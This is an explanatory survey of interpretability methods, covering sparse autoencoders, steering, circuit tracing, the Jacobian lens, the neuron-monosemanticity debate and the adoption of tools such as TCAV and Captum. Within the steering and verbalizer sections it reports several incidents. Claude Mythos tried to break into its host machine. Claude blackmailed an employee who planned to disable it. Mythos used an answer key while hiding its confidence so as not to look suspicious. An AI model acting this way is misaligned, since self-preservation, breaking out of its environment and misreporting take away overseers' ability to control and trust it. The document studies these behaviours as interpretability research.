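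This arrangement is useful only if the features rarely occur together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then exactly one is active in 99% of the cases where any are. If each is active half the time, that falls to 43%. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes such triangles in small test networks. It compares superposition to a small network simulating a larger one, with more interference as more simulated neurons share the real ones.

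Neither neuron in the example has a single meaning. The first is positive for feature 1 and negative for features 2 and 3, and the second is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3. But such polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. If a network represents two features along the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), both neurons respond to both features, even though two dimensions are enough and the features never interfere. The difference between polysemanticity and superposition matters for the dispute over neurons that began in 2026.

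### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions spread over many neurons, researchers have to recover them from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a dictionary of $m$ directions, $d_1, \dots, d_m$, where $m$ is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. An encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into $m$ feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

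$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wa + b), \qquad \hat{a} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i$$

Training sets $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions, each of which has length 1, to minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

The squared distance penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The sum penalises the total strength of the features, which drives most of them to zero for any given token. The language model itself does not change.

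The penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features. Suppose the activation vector contains a single feature with strength 1, and the SAE has found exactly the right direction for it. If $f$ is the SAE's estimate of the strength, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the estimate is 0.9, and the SAE fails to rebuild a tenth of the vector. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features.

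A one-step encoder also can't fully undo superposition. In the triangle example, no choice of weights gives the correct output (1 for each active feature and 0 for each inactive one) in every case where one or two features are active. The encoder can only do well on the common cases, which is another reason the method needs features to be rare.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2023 that SAE features were more monosemantic than neurons, meaning that each was more likely to have one consistent meaning. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on LessWrong, reports that this encouraged the field. It quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who was "now very optimistic" about superposition and called it "primarily an engineering problem", but notes that Ryan Greenblatt and other researchers doubted how much SAEs would help.

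### Naming features and steering with them

An SAE produces directions, or features, without naming them. Researchers usually name a feature by running a large amount of text through the model, collecting the passages where the feature is strongest, and asking another language model what they have in common. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, has a label for feature 9058 of an SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on one layer of the open model Qwen3-32B. A small Gemini model produced the label from 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each. It reads "James Haley or names like James+last name", which combines two hypotheses, one far broader than the other.

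A label describes when a feature is active, which may differ from what the feature does. To test its effect, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes:

$$a' = a + \alpha\, d_i$$

If a feature labelled "France" contributes to text about France, a positive $\alpha$ should produce more such text, and removing the feature should produce less. *Understanding and steering Llama 3* describes how Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, steered the open model Llama 3 8B. Goodfire trained an SAE, generated labels automatically, used gradients to find features that influenced the output, and changed those features while trying to limit the damage to the model's performance. It found that a dataset of chat transcripts gave the most useful features for a chat application.

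Steering can show that a feature's effect differs from what its label suggests. Astral Codex Ten recounts how Anthropic studied cases in which its Claude Mythos model tried to break into the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive, apparently because they took part in computations that detected risks and held the model back.

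Anthropic has also steered Claude along directions for emotions, which it found by averaging activations instead of training an SAE. In a staged test, the model learned that an employee planned to cripple it and found emails showing that the employee was having an affair. Astral Codex Ten reports that strengthening a "desperation" direction made blackmail more likely, while strengthening a "calm" direction moved the model towards accepting the plan. This is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that their names are exact. Strengthening a direction enough can also cause effects that it never has at its normal strength, so a careful test also includes removing the direction while the model processes ordinary text.

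### Are the features real?

By 2024 and 2025, the early confidence had faded. Astral Codex Ten reports that teams who mapped the same model got different features, and that features with precise labels turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any faintly religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also generally failed to outperform simpler methods on practical tasks such as lie detection.

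The loss function helps explain why the maps differ, because a dictionary can rebuild the activations well without matching the network's own units. Suppose a network represents "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" along four perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE could describe a red square with the features "red" and "square", at a total strength of 2, or with a single "red square" feature at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty favours the combined feature because its strength is lower. A larger dictionary has room for more combinations, so its size influences which concepts researchers find. Chance differences between training runs can also lead to different solutions with similar losses.

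Labels may also fit loosely because human vocabulary divides the world differently from the model. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compared units in three language models with sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning. A single unit rarely matched a sememe closely, but combinations of several units often recovered the sememe. A feature without a good one-word label may therefore still be a real part of the model.

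SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, and researchers often report the share of variance they explain, which is commonly above 90%. *stefanhex's shortform*, a series of research notes on GreaterWrong, compares this with k-means, which replaces each activation vector with the centre of its cluster. K-means explained between 72% and 87%, and clustering combined with PCA did about as well as basic SAEs. Much of the variance that SAEs explain therefore reflects broad groupings in the data that a much simpler method can find. Even when an SAE explains 90% of the variance, its typical error is about 32% as large as the activations' typical distance from their average, because 32% is roughly the square root of the unexplained 10%. The missing part could matter a great deal for a particular answer.

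Researchers can check sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by comparing results from trained networks with results from networks with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues checked saliency maps. Some SAE features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but the common summary scores are often similar for trained and random networks. A random network may largely preserve the structure already in the text, so a high average interpretability score can reflect that structure rather than what the model learned.

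The whole approach assumes that everything in a network divides into directions, and that each direction will mean something to people when they look at it alone. There is plenty of evidence that networks represent many properties as directions. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, points out that this evidence only weakly supports the first assumption and supports the second even less.

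One response to these criticisms is to select features more carefully. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* finds that more stable units also have more consistent meanings, so stability could help separate reliable features from accidental ones. Another response is to claim less for SAEs. Some of the people who use them accept that they are a sophisticated form of clustering with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms, and treat each feature as a hypothesis to test by intervention. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a tool for exploration, but it gives up the hope that their features are the concepts the model actually uses.

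*Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a research agenda by authors from Google DeepMind, Goodfire, MIT and many other organisations, reviews the field and argues that its methods need both conceptual and practical improvements before it can achieve its aim. It defines that aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's abilities in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. Given that aim, a list of well-labelled features is only a start, because it doesn't explain how the model gets from one feature to the next.

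### Tracing a computation

Researchers use circuit tracing to look for those connections. They first replace the MLPs with transcoders, which resemble SAEs. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input using a few active features, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations it receives. Some transcoders write to several later layers at once, which makes it easier to follow a feature through the model.

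The software then computes how much each active feature contributes to each later one for a single prompt. If a feature has strength 2 and adds 0.5 to a later feature per unit of strength, the connection between them has a value of 1. The result is an attribution graph, which runs from the tokens of the prompt through the features to the output. For a question about the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the graph might show a path from "Eiffel Tower" through "France" to "euro". Researchers prune the weak connections, group similar features, and then intervene in the original model to test whether the path affects its output.

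They need this last step because the graph describes the replacement model and includes error terms for whatever the transcoders miss. The usual version of the graph also takes the attention pattern as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to the first word.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) note in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* that most circuit studies use small sets of hand-picked prompts, which assumes that the model's computations follow human categories of task. This partly restores the limitation that feature discovery was supposed to remove. As an exception, they cite Marks and colleagues, whose automatic procedure found thousands of circuits made of SAE features.

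Transcoder features may also be less of an advance over neurons than researchers had assumed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) identifies transcoder features that each match a single neuron already in the model in what activates them, how strongly they activate, and what they add to the output. The number of such features depends on how researchers train the transcoder and how large it is.

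### Representations that a model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published a paper on verbalizable representations, the parts of a model's internal state that it can report in words. The method is the Jacobian lens, which Astral Codex Ten explains in its overview. It measures how much each activation $a$ in a middle layer raises the model's tendency to say a particular word, and averages over about a thousand prompts:

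$$v_{\text{France}} = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{\partial\, \ell_{\text{France}}}{\partial a}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{France}}$ is the model's score for the word "France". Averaging removes associations that hold only in one context. In a British text about the Napoleonic Wars, "enemy" should make "France" more likely, but the two words have no general link. Suppose the gradients for three prompts are (1, 0.9), (1, −0.8) and (1, −0.1). Their average is (1, 0), which keeps only the part that all three share.

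TCAV takes gradients of the model's output with respect to its internal activations and compares them with a concept activation vector (CAV). The Jacobian lens uses the average gradient itself as the direction, so researchers can compute a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary without collecting examples. Concepts that have no short name are harder to capture this way.

Astral Codex Ten describes several experiments on the J-space, the space of these directions. When the researchers asked Claude what it was thinking about, its answers matched the concepts active there, and when they inserted a concept, Claude named that concept. Telling Claude to think about a topic without mentioning it also activated the topic there. The overview compares the J-space to access consciousness, the information a person can report, and stresses that this implies nothing about whether the model has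 experiences.

The method nearly guarantees some of these results. The researchers defined the "France" direction by its tendency to produce the word "France", so it is unsurprising that inserting it makes the model say "France". An experiment on a concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer provides stronger evidence. When the model worked out which currency people use in the country with the Eiffel Tower, "France" became active, although the correct answer was "the euro". When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's currency instead. A direction that only prepared the model to say "France" would not have changed the currency, so the experiment suggests that later layers use these representations in reasoning, at least on short questions of this kind.

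An activation verbalizer describes activations in whole sentences. Researchers give a language model the activations of another model and reward correct statements about the text being processed or about a hidden instruction. A variant, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into text and then reconstructs the activations from that text, much as an SAE reconstructs them from its features. In one test, Mythos came across an answer key and gave the right answer with low confidence. According to the verbalizer's output, high confidence would "look suspicious".

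A sentence is far easier to read than a list of features, but the interpreter that writes it is itself a large network that nobody fully understands. Astral Codex Ten warns that the interpreter tends to guess when it lacks information and may miss kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training. Researchers need to test even its fluent sentences by intervention, just as they need to test feature labels.

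### Do most neurons have one main job?

On 15 October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata had helped create the view he was disputing by co-authoring a 2020 paper that presented a neuron in GoogLeNet (also called Inception v1) as a textbook case of polysemanticity because it responded to both cats and cars.

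His new explanation is that the neuron detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

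Cammarata argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and branches out to related ones during training. In the essay's main example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated. Superposition, by contrast, would put unrelated things in the same neurons because they rarely occur together.

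Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in his newsletter, thezvi. The quoted text includes another case from a large language model, a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary, but when Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. Cammarata concludes that people often call a neuron polysemantic because they haven't yet found a good explanation for it.

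The essay's headline figures come from two models.

| Model and year | What researchers counted | Criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | An automatic explanation passed the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

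In Qwen3-32B, a further 7% of poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata could not yet explain 2% to 4%. Hindustan Times reports the GPT-2 XL figures, which at least concern the same model. The sample is also large enough, since the sampling error for a 70% share of 500 neurons would be only about four percentage points either way.

The two measurements used different criteria, however. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, the software had a language model write an explanation of each neuron and scored how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activations. A low score could mean that the neuron had no single meaning or that the language model had failed to find one. The 2026 figure is the share of neurons for which Cammarata, with much better AI tools, could find one main meaning. A neuron can pass this test even if a short description still predicts its activations poorly. The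 rise from 1.7% to 70% reflects both better tools and a different criterion, and nobody can tell from the two numbers how much each contributed.

The 90% figure is for a different model and a different unit, the neuron pole, which is either the positive or the negative end of a neuron's range. If 90% of poles are readable, meaning that they have one main job, then 80% to 90% of neurons have two readable poles, depending on how often the unreadable ones occur in the same neuron. A neuron with two readable poles may still have two separate jobs, one for each pole. Mowshowitz considers the result important but likewise warns that the essay does not show a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

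Head Topics adds that the shares depend on thresholds, and these could make a large difference. For example, a neuron might reach 10 on one token in 10,000, always for the same concept, and 0.1 on a tenth of all tokens for no clear reason. Over a long text, the weak activations would add up to ten times as much as the strong ones. An audit of only the strong activations would suggest that the neuron responds to just one concept.

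Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

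This objection is hard to dismiss, because a determined observer can find a common theme in almost any list. Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball's newsletter, illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. But "made in Italy" explains the list only if the neuron also responds to Italian products the observer hadn't seen when choosing the label, and ignores similar products from elsewhere. The V-shape account has some support of this kind. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. However, a few well-chosen cases don't establish how often such explanations hold across a whole model.

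Nanda also worries that even if researchers can make sense of part of what each neuron does, they can't easily guarantee a complete picture, because neurons can act in combination. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that helps carry out a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata has moved away from treating neurons as nouns and now compares them to control flow in a program, where what matters is what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. He also expects each explanation to constrain the others, so understanding a whole network may be easier than isolating a vague concept such as deception. He labels the essay a working hypothesis, and this expectation is its most speculative part.

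The older view remains common in the research literature. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) treated polysemantic neurons as widespread and used several language-model agents to explain their multiple meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published a month after the essay, still gives superposition as a main reason for polysemantic neurons.

### Groups of neurons

In November 2026, Goodfire followed the essay with two larger studies. A companion paper on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found short descriptions that could predict when neurons would be strongly active. The other study, by Shilov and colleagues, searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that work together, which bears more directly on Nanda's worry about combinations. Both studies come from Cammarata's own company, so neither independently replicates his audit.

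Shilov and colleagues ran ten million prompts through the model and scored each neuron's influence on the most likely next token $y$:

$$\text{score} = \left|\, h \times \frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial h} \,\right|$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network of links into communities. Nobody had to say in advance what the communities should do.

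They then tested the communities on new prompts. A community is necessary if setting its neurons to zero changes the model's predictions substantially. It is sufficient if the predictions stay nearly the same when the researchers keep the community and set almost all the other MLP neurons in the same layers to zero. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence had to be at least 0.7 in the necessity test and no more than 0.2 in the sufficiency test. Removing everything in those layers also had to change the predictions, because otherwise any community would look sufficient.

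One community of six neurons makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing it gave a median divergence of 4.99. For example, after "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicted "essential", but without the community it predicted "crucial". The six layers that contain these neurons have 86,016 neurons in total. Keeping only the six, plus four others that are active on a large share of all prompts, gave a divergence of just 0.053.

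The neurons in this group partly duplicate one another. Keeping only the strongest one preserves most of the effect, but removing only that one changes almost nothing because the others compensate. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Other groups are more fragile. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

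For 10.3% of the new prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a community of at most 128 neurons that passed all the tests in at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. For 3.3% of prompts, a community passed in at least twelve layers together. These results explain only what particular layers contribute, because attention and all the other layers keep working normally during the tests. A prompt that counts as explained may therefore still depend mostly on unexamined computation.

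The behaviours are also rather simple. A language model sorted the communities by function and put 42.3% of them under common phrases, such as "make up", and 19.5% under suppressing particular tokens. Only 3.7% involved retrieval or computation, though this group includes communities for addition and multiplication. Shilov and colleagues caution that these labels may be wrong or too broad, and that their method may miss some groups. The method examines only the last token of each prompt, for example, so it can't find neurons that process the numbers in "2+5=" at earlier positions and pass them on.

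## Which methods have frameworks and cloud platforms taken up?

Software has to interrupt a model partway through its computation to switch off a group of neurons, as Shilov and colleagues did in Llama 3.1 8B. PyTorch lets users do this with hooks. A hook is a function that the user attaches to one part of a network, and PyTorch calls it every time that part runs. The hook can copy the activations or change them before the next layer receives them.

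### What the frameworks themselves provide

Once a user has a CAV for "striped", a hook and a gradient are enough to compute a TCAV score:

```python
saved = {}

def keep(module, inputs, output):
    saved["a"] = output

handle = model.layer3.register_forward_hook(keep)
logits = model(zebra_images)
grads = torch.autograd.grad(logits[:, zebra].sum(), saved["a"])[0]
handle.remove()

score = ((grads * cav).flatten(1).sum(1) > 0).float().mean()
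```

The hook function, `keep`, stores the output of one layer while the network processes the zebra photographs. The line with `autograd` computes the gradient of each photograph's zebra logit with respect to that layer's activations. The last line combines these gradients with the CAV to compute the TCAV score.

If a hook returns a value, PyTorch passes that value on in place of the layer's own output. Steering therefore takes two lines:

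```python
def steer(module, inputs, output):
    return output + 4 * direction
```

TensorFlow users can get the same information by building a second model that ends at the chosen layer and recording the computation after it to get gradients.

Hooks and gradients are general tools that programmers also use for ordinary debugging. The frameworks provide nothing specific to concepts, so other software collects examples, trains the linear classifier, compares the result with random directions and displays it. Libraries also work around details of the framework. For example, some network layers save memory by overwriting their input. This broke several attribution methods in Captum, PyTorch's interpretability library, until its developers switched to a different kind of hook.

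### Google's TCAV code

According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Google's repository dates from 3 July 2018, a year before the KDnuggets article. Kim and colleagues then released three versions of an installable package in June 2019.

Development then slowed. TensorFlow's *Releases* page on GitHub lists only two releases, the original code and a redesign that made it easier to use other types of model and data. In November 2026, the newest package from Kim and colleagues was still version 0.2.2. DepScope, a service that rates software packages, dates that version to 23 February 2021. A copy of the repository's record from spring 2025 shows 17 open issues and a last change in July 2024. Ecosyste.ms did not list the repository as archived.

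TCAV's repository belongs to the TensorFlow organisation on GitHub, but TCAV isn't part of TensorFlow, and users install it separately. The example in the instructions starts from a "session", an object that TensorFlow 2 removed from normal use in 2019, so anyone with a newer model will probably have to adapt some code. TCAV has reached the first degree of adoption, public code, but is not yet a maintained library.

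Groups other than TensorFlow's own developers have written interpretability libraries for it. Sicara, a company in Paris, published tf-explain, which can produce integrated-gradients maps while a Keras model trains. Ecosyste.ms dates version 0.3.1 of tf-explain to February 2021. Xplique, from the French research project DEEL, includes TCAV and CRAFT.

### TCAV in Captum

Facebook, now Meta, released Captum in October 2019, three months after the forecast. Facebook AI's *Open-sourcing Captum* described it as a collection of attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, with a tool for displaying the results. The first release had no concept-based methods.

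The second release, in 2020, added guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Both had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test two years earlier, and the papers that partly restored confidence in guided backpropagation had not yet appeared.

Version 0.4, which Meta AI (2021) announced on 21 September 2021, added TCAV. This is the clearest confirmation of the forecast, because a little over two years after the KDnuggets article, the developers of a mainstream framework's main interpretability library had adopted the method it described.

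They also extended the method beyond the original image experiments. In Meta AI's example, the network judged whether film reviews were positive, and the concept was a list of positive adjectives. The researchers compared this list with five sets of neutral words in two layers of the network, and the positive adjectives mattered much more in every comparison. This is a sensible check that the software works, but the result is unsurprising because a sentiment classifier should respond to positive adjectives.

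Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability* documents what the software does and what it leaves to the user. A user supplies a model, the names of one or more layers and a set of examples for each concept. The software trains the CAVs and returns two scores for each concept in each layer. One is the usual share of positive derivatives. The other takes size into account:

$$\text{magnitude score} = \frac{\text{sum of the positive derivatives}}{\text{sum of the absolute values of all derivatives}}$$

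The four zebras in the earlier example have derivatives of 0.6, 0.7, −0.2 and 1.6, so their magnitude score is 2.9 / 3.1, or about 0.94. This formula cannot give more than 1, but Captum's tutorial shows magnitudes of 1.08 and 2.20 for stripes. The documentation and the tutorial evidently describe different calculations, so users should check the code before comparing magnitudes.

The function that returns the scores doesn't test whether they differ from those of random directions. Users have to supply several random sets and run the statistical test themselves. They also need their own concept images. Captum's tutorial uses 120 pictures for each texture, which users must download beforehand. It refers them to Google's old TCAV repository for instructions.

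Captum also saves each CAV to disk and loads it again when someone requests the same concepts and layer. This saves time, but a user who repeats an analysis to see how much the score varies may get the same stored vector and wrongly conclude that the method is perfectly stable. Judging by the documented file names, someone who retrains the network without changing the folder could also get a CAV from the old version. The `force_train` option makes Captum recompute the vector.

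Captum lets users replace its linear classifier with any component that learns from the activations and returns one set of weights per concept. A user could therefore add the difference-of-means CAV that Pahde and colleagues recommend without changing the rest of Captum.

### What Captum added after TCAV

Concept methods did not become a growing part of the library. The table follows the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*.

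| Version | Main additions | Changes to concept methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (2021) | TCAV, robustness tests, another attribution method | First appearance |
| 0.4.1 (2021) | Tutorials | Two TCAV tutorials and a fix for an error on graphics processors |
| 0.5 (2022) | Influence of individual training examples | New options for TCAV |
| 0.6 (2023) | Components that learn which inputs a network can do without | A fix for concepts appearing in the wrong order |
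| 0.7 (2023) | Attribution for language models | None listed |
| 0.8 (2025) | Influence functions and more language-model attribution | None listed |

Before version 0.6 fixed the error, the order of the concepts could change in the output, so a user who read the scores by position might have assigned the score for "striped" to "dotted".

Version 0.7 introduced a way to divide a prompt into meaningful parts. In the release notes' example, the prompt describes Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, and asks the model to continue a sentence about his personal interests. The user marks five parts of the prompt and gives each a replacement, such as "Sarah" for "Dave" and "doctor" for "lawyer". The software swaps in different combinations of replacements, measures how the probability of the model's original answer changes, and uses these changes to estimate a Shapley value for each part.

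The scores depend on the replacements. Replacing "lawyer" with "judge" might hardly change the answer, while "fisherman" might change it a lot. The method is still attribution, but it lets users choose features that mean something to them, which was one of the attractions of TCAV.

The influence functions in version 0.8 explain a prediction through the training data. They estimate how the error on a test example $x$ would change if training example $z$ counted slightly less and somebody retrained the model:

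$$\text{influence} = \nabla L(x)^{\mathsf{T}}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how this gradient changes with the weights. For a network with a million weights, $H$ has a trillion entries, so one of Captum's two versions approximates the result without building all of $H$. The other builds $H$ exactly, which is practical only for small networks or a small subset of the weights.

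Captum's newer features explain predictions through parts of the prompt or through training examples. In a copy of the documentation from January 2026, TCAV was still the only method in the concept module, which had no ACE, CRAFT or sparse autoencoders. By July, version 0.9.0 was available on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and TCAV is the only concept method its description mentions. Captum Insights, the display tool from 2019, had been retired by then, but users can still run TCAV with current versions of PyTorch.

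### How widely do people use these libraries?

Download counts give a rough idea of how much the libraries differ in use. The weekly figures below come from DepScope's *shap* page and its pages on Captum and the TCAV package, in copies from April and May 2026. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to follow. The star counts come from DepScope for SHAP and from Ecosyste.ms for the other two, in copies from 2025 and 2026.

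| Library | Weekly downloads | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3,339,497 | 25,354 |
| Captum | 108,350 | 5,416 |
| Google's TCAV package | 16 | 634 |

These download counts don't show how many people use a package, because companies' automated systems may install the same package many times a day, and other software installs SHAP as a component. According to PyPI Stats, some organisations also keep complete copies of the package index, and their downloads can count too. The TCAV package, with only 16 downloads a week, may have hardly any human users, although people can also copy the code directly from GitHub.

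The counts also vary by source and date. Cloudsmith's *captum* lists 59,740 weekly downloads in December 2025, little more than half the figure DepScope gave a few months later. ClickHouse's *shap* lists 7.5 million downloads of SHAP in one month of 2025, about 1.7 million a week. Even if each figure were wrong by a factor of two or three, SHAP would still have far more downloads than Captum, and Captum far more than the TCAV package.

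However, the gap between SHAP and Captum isn't a fair comparison of attribution methods with concept-based ones. Many people use SHAP for models made of decision trees, which have no layers of activations to test. Captum includes its own version of SHAP alongside TCAV, so its downloads don't show how many users run concept tests.

### Cloud platforms

A company that rents machine-learning software from a cloud provider may never install any of these libraries. Google offered such customers Vertex Explainable AI, part of its Vertex AI platform. They could turn on explanations when they deployed a model and then request them along with its predictions.

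The service computed sampled Shapley values and integrated gradients. For images, it also offered XRAI, which combines integrated-gradients scores into regions so that people don't have to interpret scattered pixels. It could also return training examples similar to the input. It did not offer TCAV, although Google researchers had invented it.

Google Cloud deprecated the service on 16 March 2026 and stopped adding features. Customers' requests for explanations will stop working when it shuts the service down on 16 March 2027. It suggests the open-source libraries SHAP and LIME as alternatives.

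Google Cloud gives no reason for this decision. For most of the other products on its list of retirements, it directs customers to another Google product, such as Gemini for text classification, but for explanations it directs them to software they must run themselves. Customers then have to choose the background data, pay for the many extra predictions each explanation needs, and store the results. Neither SHAP nor LIME replaces the search for similar training examples.

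Amazon and Microsoft also built their services around attribution. Amazon launched SageMaker Clarify in December 2020 with Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that adapts LIME's linear fit. Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard for Azure Machine Learning takes its feature-importance scores from InterpretML, the company's open-source library.

Attribution suits a general platform well. Kernel SHAP, for example, only sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs, so the same service can explain a neural network, a set of decision trees or a model the customer wrote in unusual software. It also uses data the customer already has. TCAV, by contrast, needs a neural network, access to its layers and new examples for each concept.

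The forecast is therefore least accurate for the third degree of adoption, support in a commercial product. The closest exception is Meta AI's 2021 statement that Captum could be used with the commercial monitoring platform Fiddler. This gave customers a possible way to use TCAV, but that is different from Fiddler offering concept tests as a documented feature.

### Separate tools for language models

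Researchers who study language models have built their own software, most of it on top of PyTorch. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created, names the intermediate results in many open models, so a user can save or change any of them without searching through each model's code. It originally rewrote every supported model in a common form. This made experiments easy to transfer between models, but somebody had to add each new architecture by hand.

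By default, TransformerLens combined some weights in its rewritten models to make the calculations easier to analyse. This didn't change a model's predictions, but it did change some of its internal activations. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original activations could therefore give poor results on the rewritten model.

The library nnsight avoids this by wrapping the original PyTorch model. The user writes ordinary-looking code that reads or replaces activations, and the library runs it as the model runs. It can also send the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service that runs large open models on shared computers, which helps academics whose own machines can't run them.

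Other tools supply or display the features:

- SAELens trains sparse autoencoders and loads ones that other people have trained.
- Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind first released in 2024, is a collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders for the company's open Gemma models. Researchers can study the features without paying to train the dictionary.
- Neuronpedia, besides cataloguing features, lets people steer some models with them in a browser.
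- circuit-tracer, released in 2025, computes attribution graphs for open models that have suitable transcoders.

These tools cover most of the methods in the previous section. They follow TCAV's general idea of looking for meaningful directions in the activations, but mostly don't use its procedure of collecting examples and testing one class at a time. Whether they count towards the forecast depends on how loosely one reads "some of these ideas", because they belong to the research community around PyTorch, and PyTorch itself still provides only hooks.

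Hugging Face's transformers library, the usual way to load open language models, has a little direct support for interpretability. With the option `output_hidden_states`, a model returns the vector for every token after each layer, which is enough to train a probe or apply many sparse autoencoders. Users still need a hook to read the individual neurons inside each MLP.

### Why activations are hard to reach

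Hooks work best when a framework carries out each operation separately and writes every result to memory. Software that runs models for customers avoids this because moving numbers to and from memory takes time. A compiler can fuse several operations into one graphics processor program that keeps the intermediate results in a small, fast memory and then discards them, so a hook can't copy them.

In each attention head, for example, one of several units that work in parallel in a layer, a model compares every token with every other. With 8,192 tokens, that makes about 67 million comparisons. Stored as 16-bit numbers, they would fill 134 megabytes per head, or 4.3 gigabytes for a layer with 32 heads. FlashAttention, a widely used fused program, computes the result in small blocks and never stores the full table of comparisons, so researchers who want to see the attention pattern have to use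 a slower implementation of attention.

By default, a model compiled with PyTorch may also skip a hook that the user attaches after compilation. The code then runs without an error message, but the hook records nothing or fails to steer the model.

Hooks are also harder to use when a model serves many users at once. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, processes tokens from different people's requests together, so a simple steering hook would change everyone's answers unless the software tracks which tokens belong to which request. vLLM can also reuse earlier work when two prompts start with the same text. The model then doesn't process the shared text again, so a hook has no new activations to copy for it. The nnsight library has a vLLM integration that handles some of this bookkeeping, but it is meant for researchers, and most services don't run it by default.

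Closed models are a harder barrier, because users can't get around it by writing more code. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let customers send text to their main models and receive text back, but don't give them the activations or gradients. Customers therefore can't compute a CAV, apply a sparse autoencoder or trace a circuit. They can still change parts of a prompt and see how the answer changes, as LIME and the sampling methods in Captum do. A company can study its own closed model with any method, but outsiders have to rely on what it publishes.

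Storage is the last major cost. In a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, the vector for each token has 4,096 numbers. Saving it for a million tokens in one layer takes

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 8.2 \text{ gigabytes}$$

All 32 layers would take about 262 gigabytes, while the text would fit into a few megabytes. For a billion tokens, a single layer would take 8.2 terabytes. Developers of sparse autoencoders therefore often compute activations in batches, train on them and delete them, so they have to run the model again to train another autoencoder later.

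Values for individual neurons take up even more space. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each layer, or 458,752 in total. Shilov and colleagues would have needed about 9.2 terabytes to save a value for every neuron at the last token of each of their ten million prompts. They kept only the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, or 160 per prompt.

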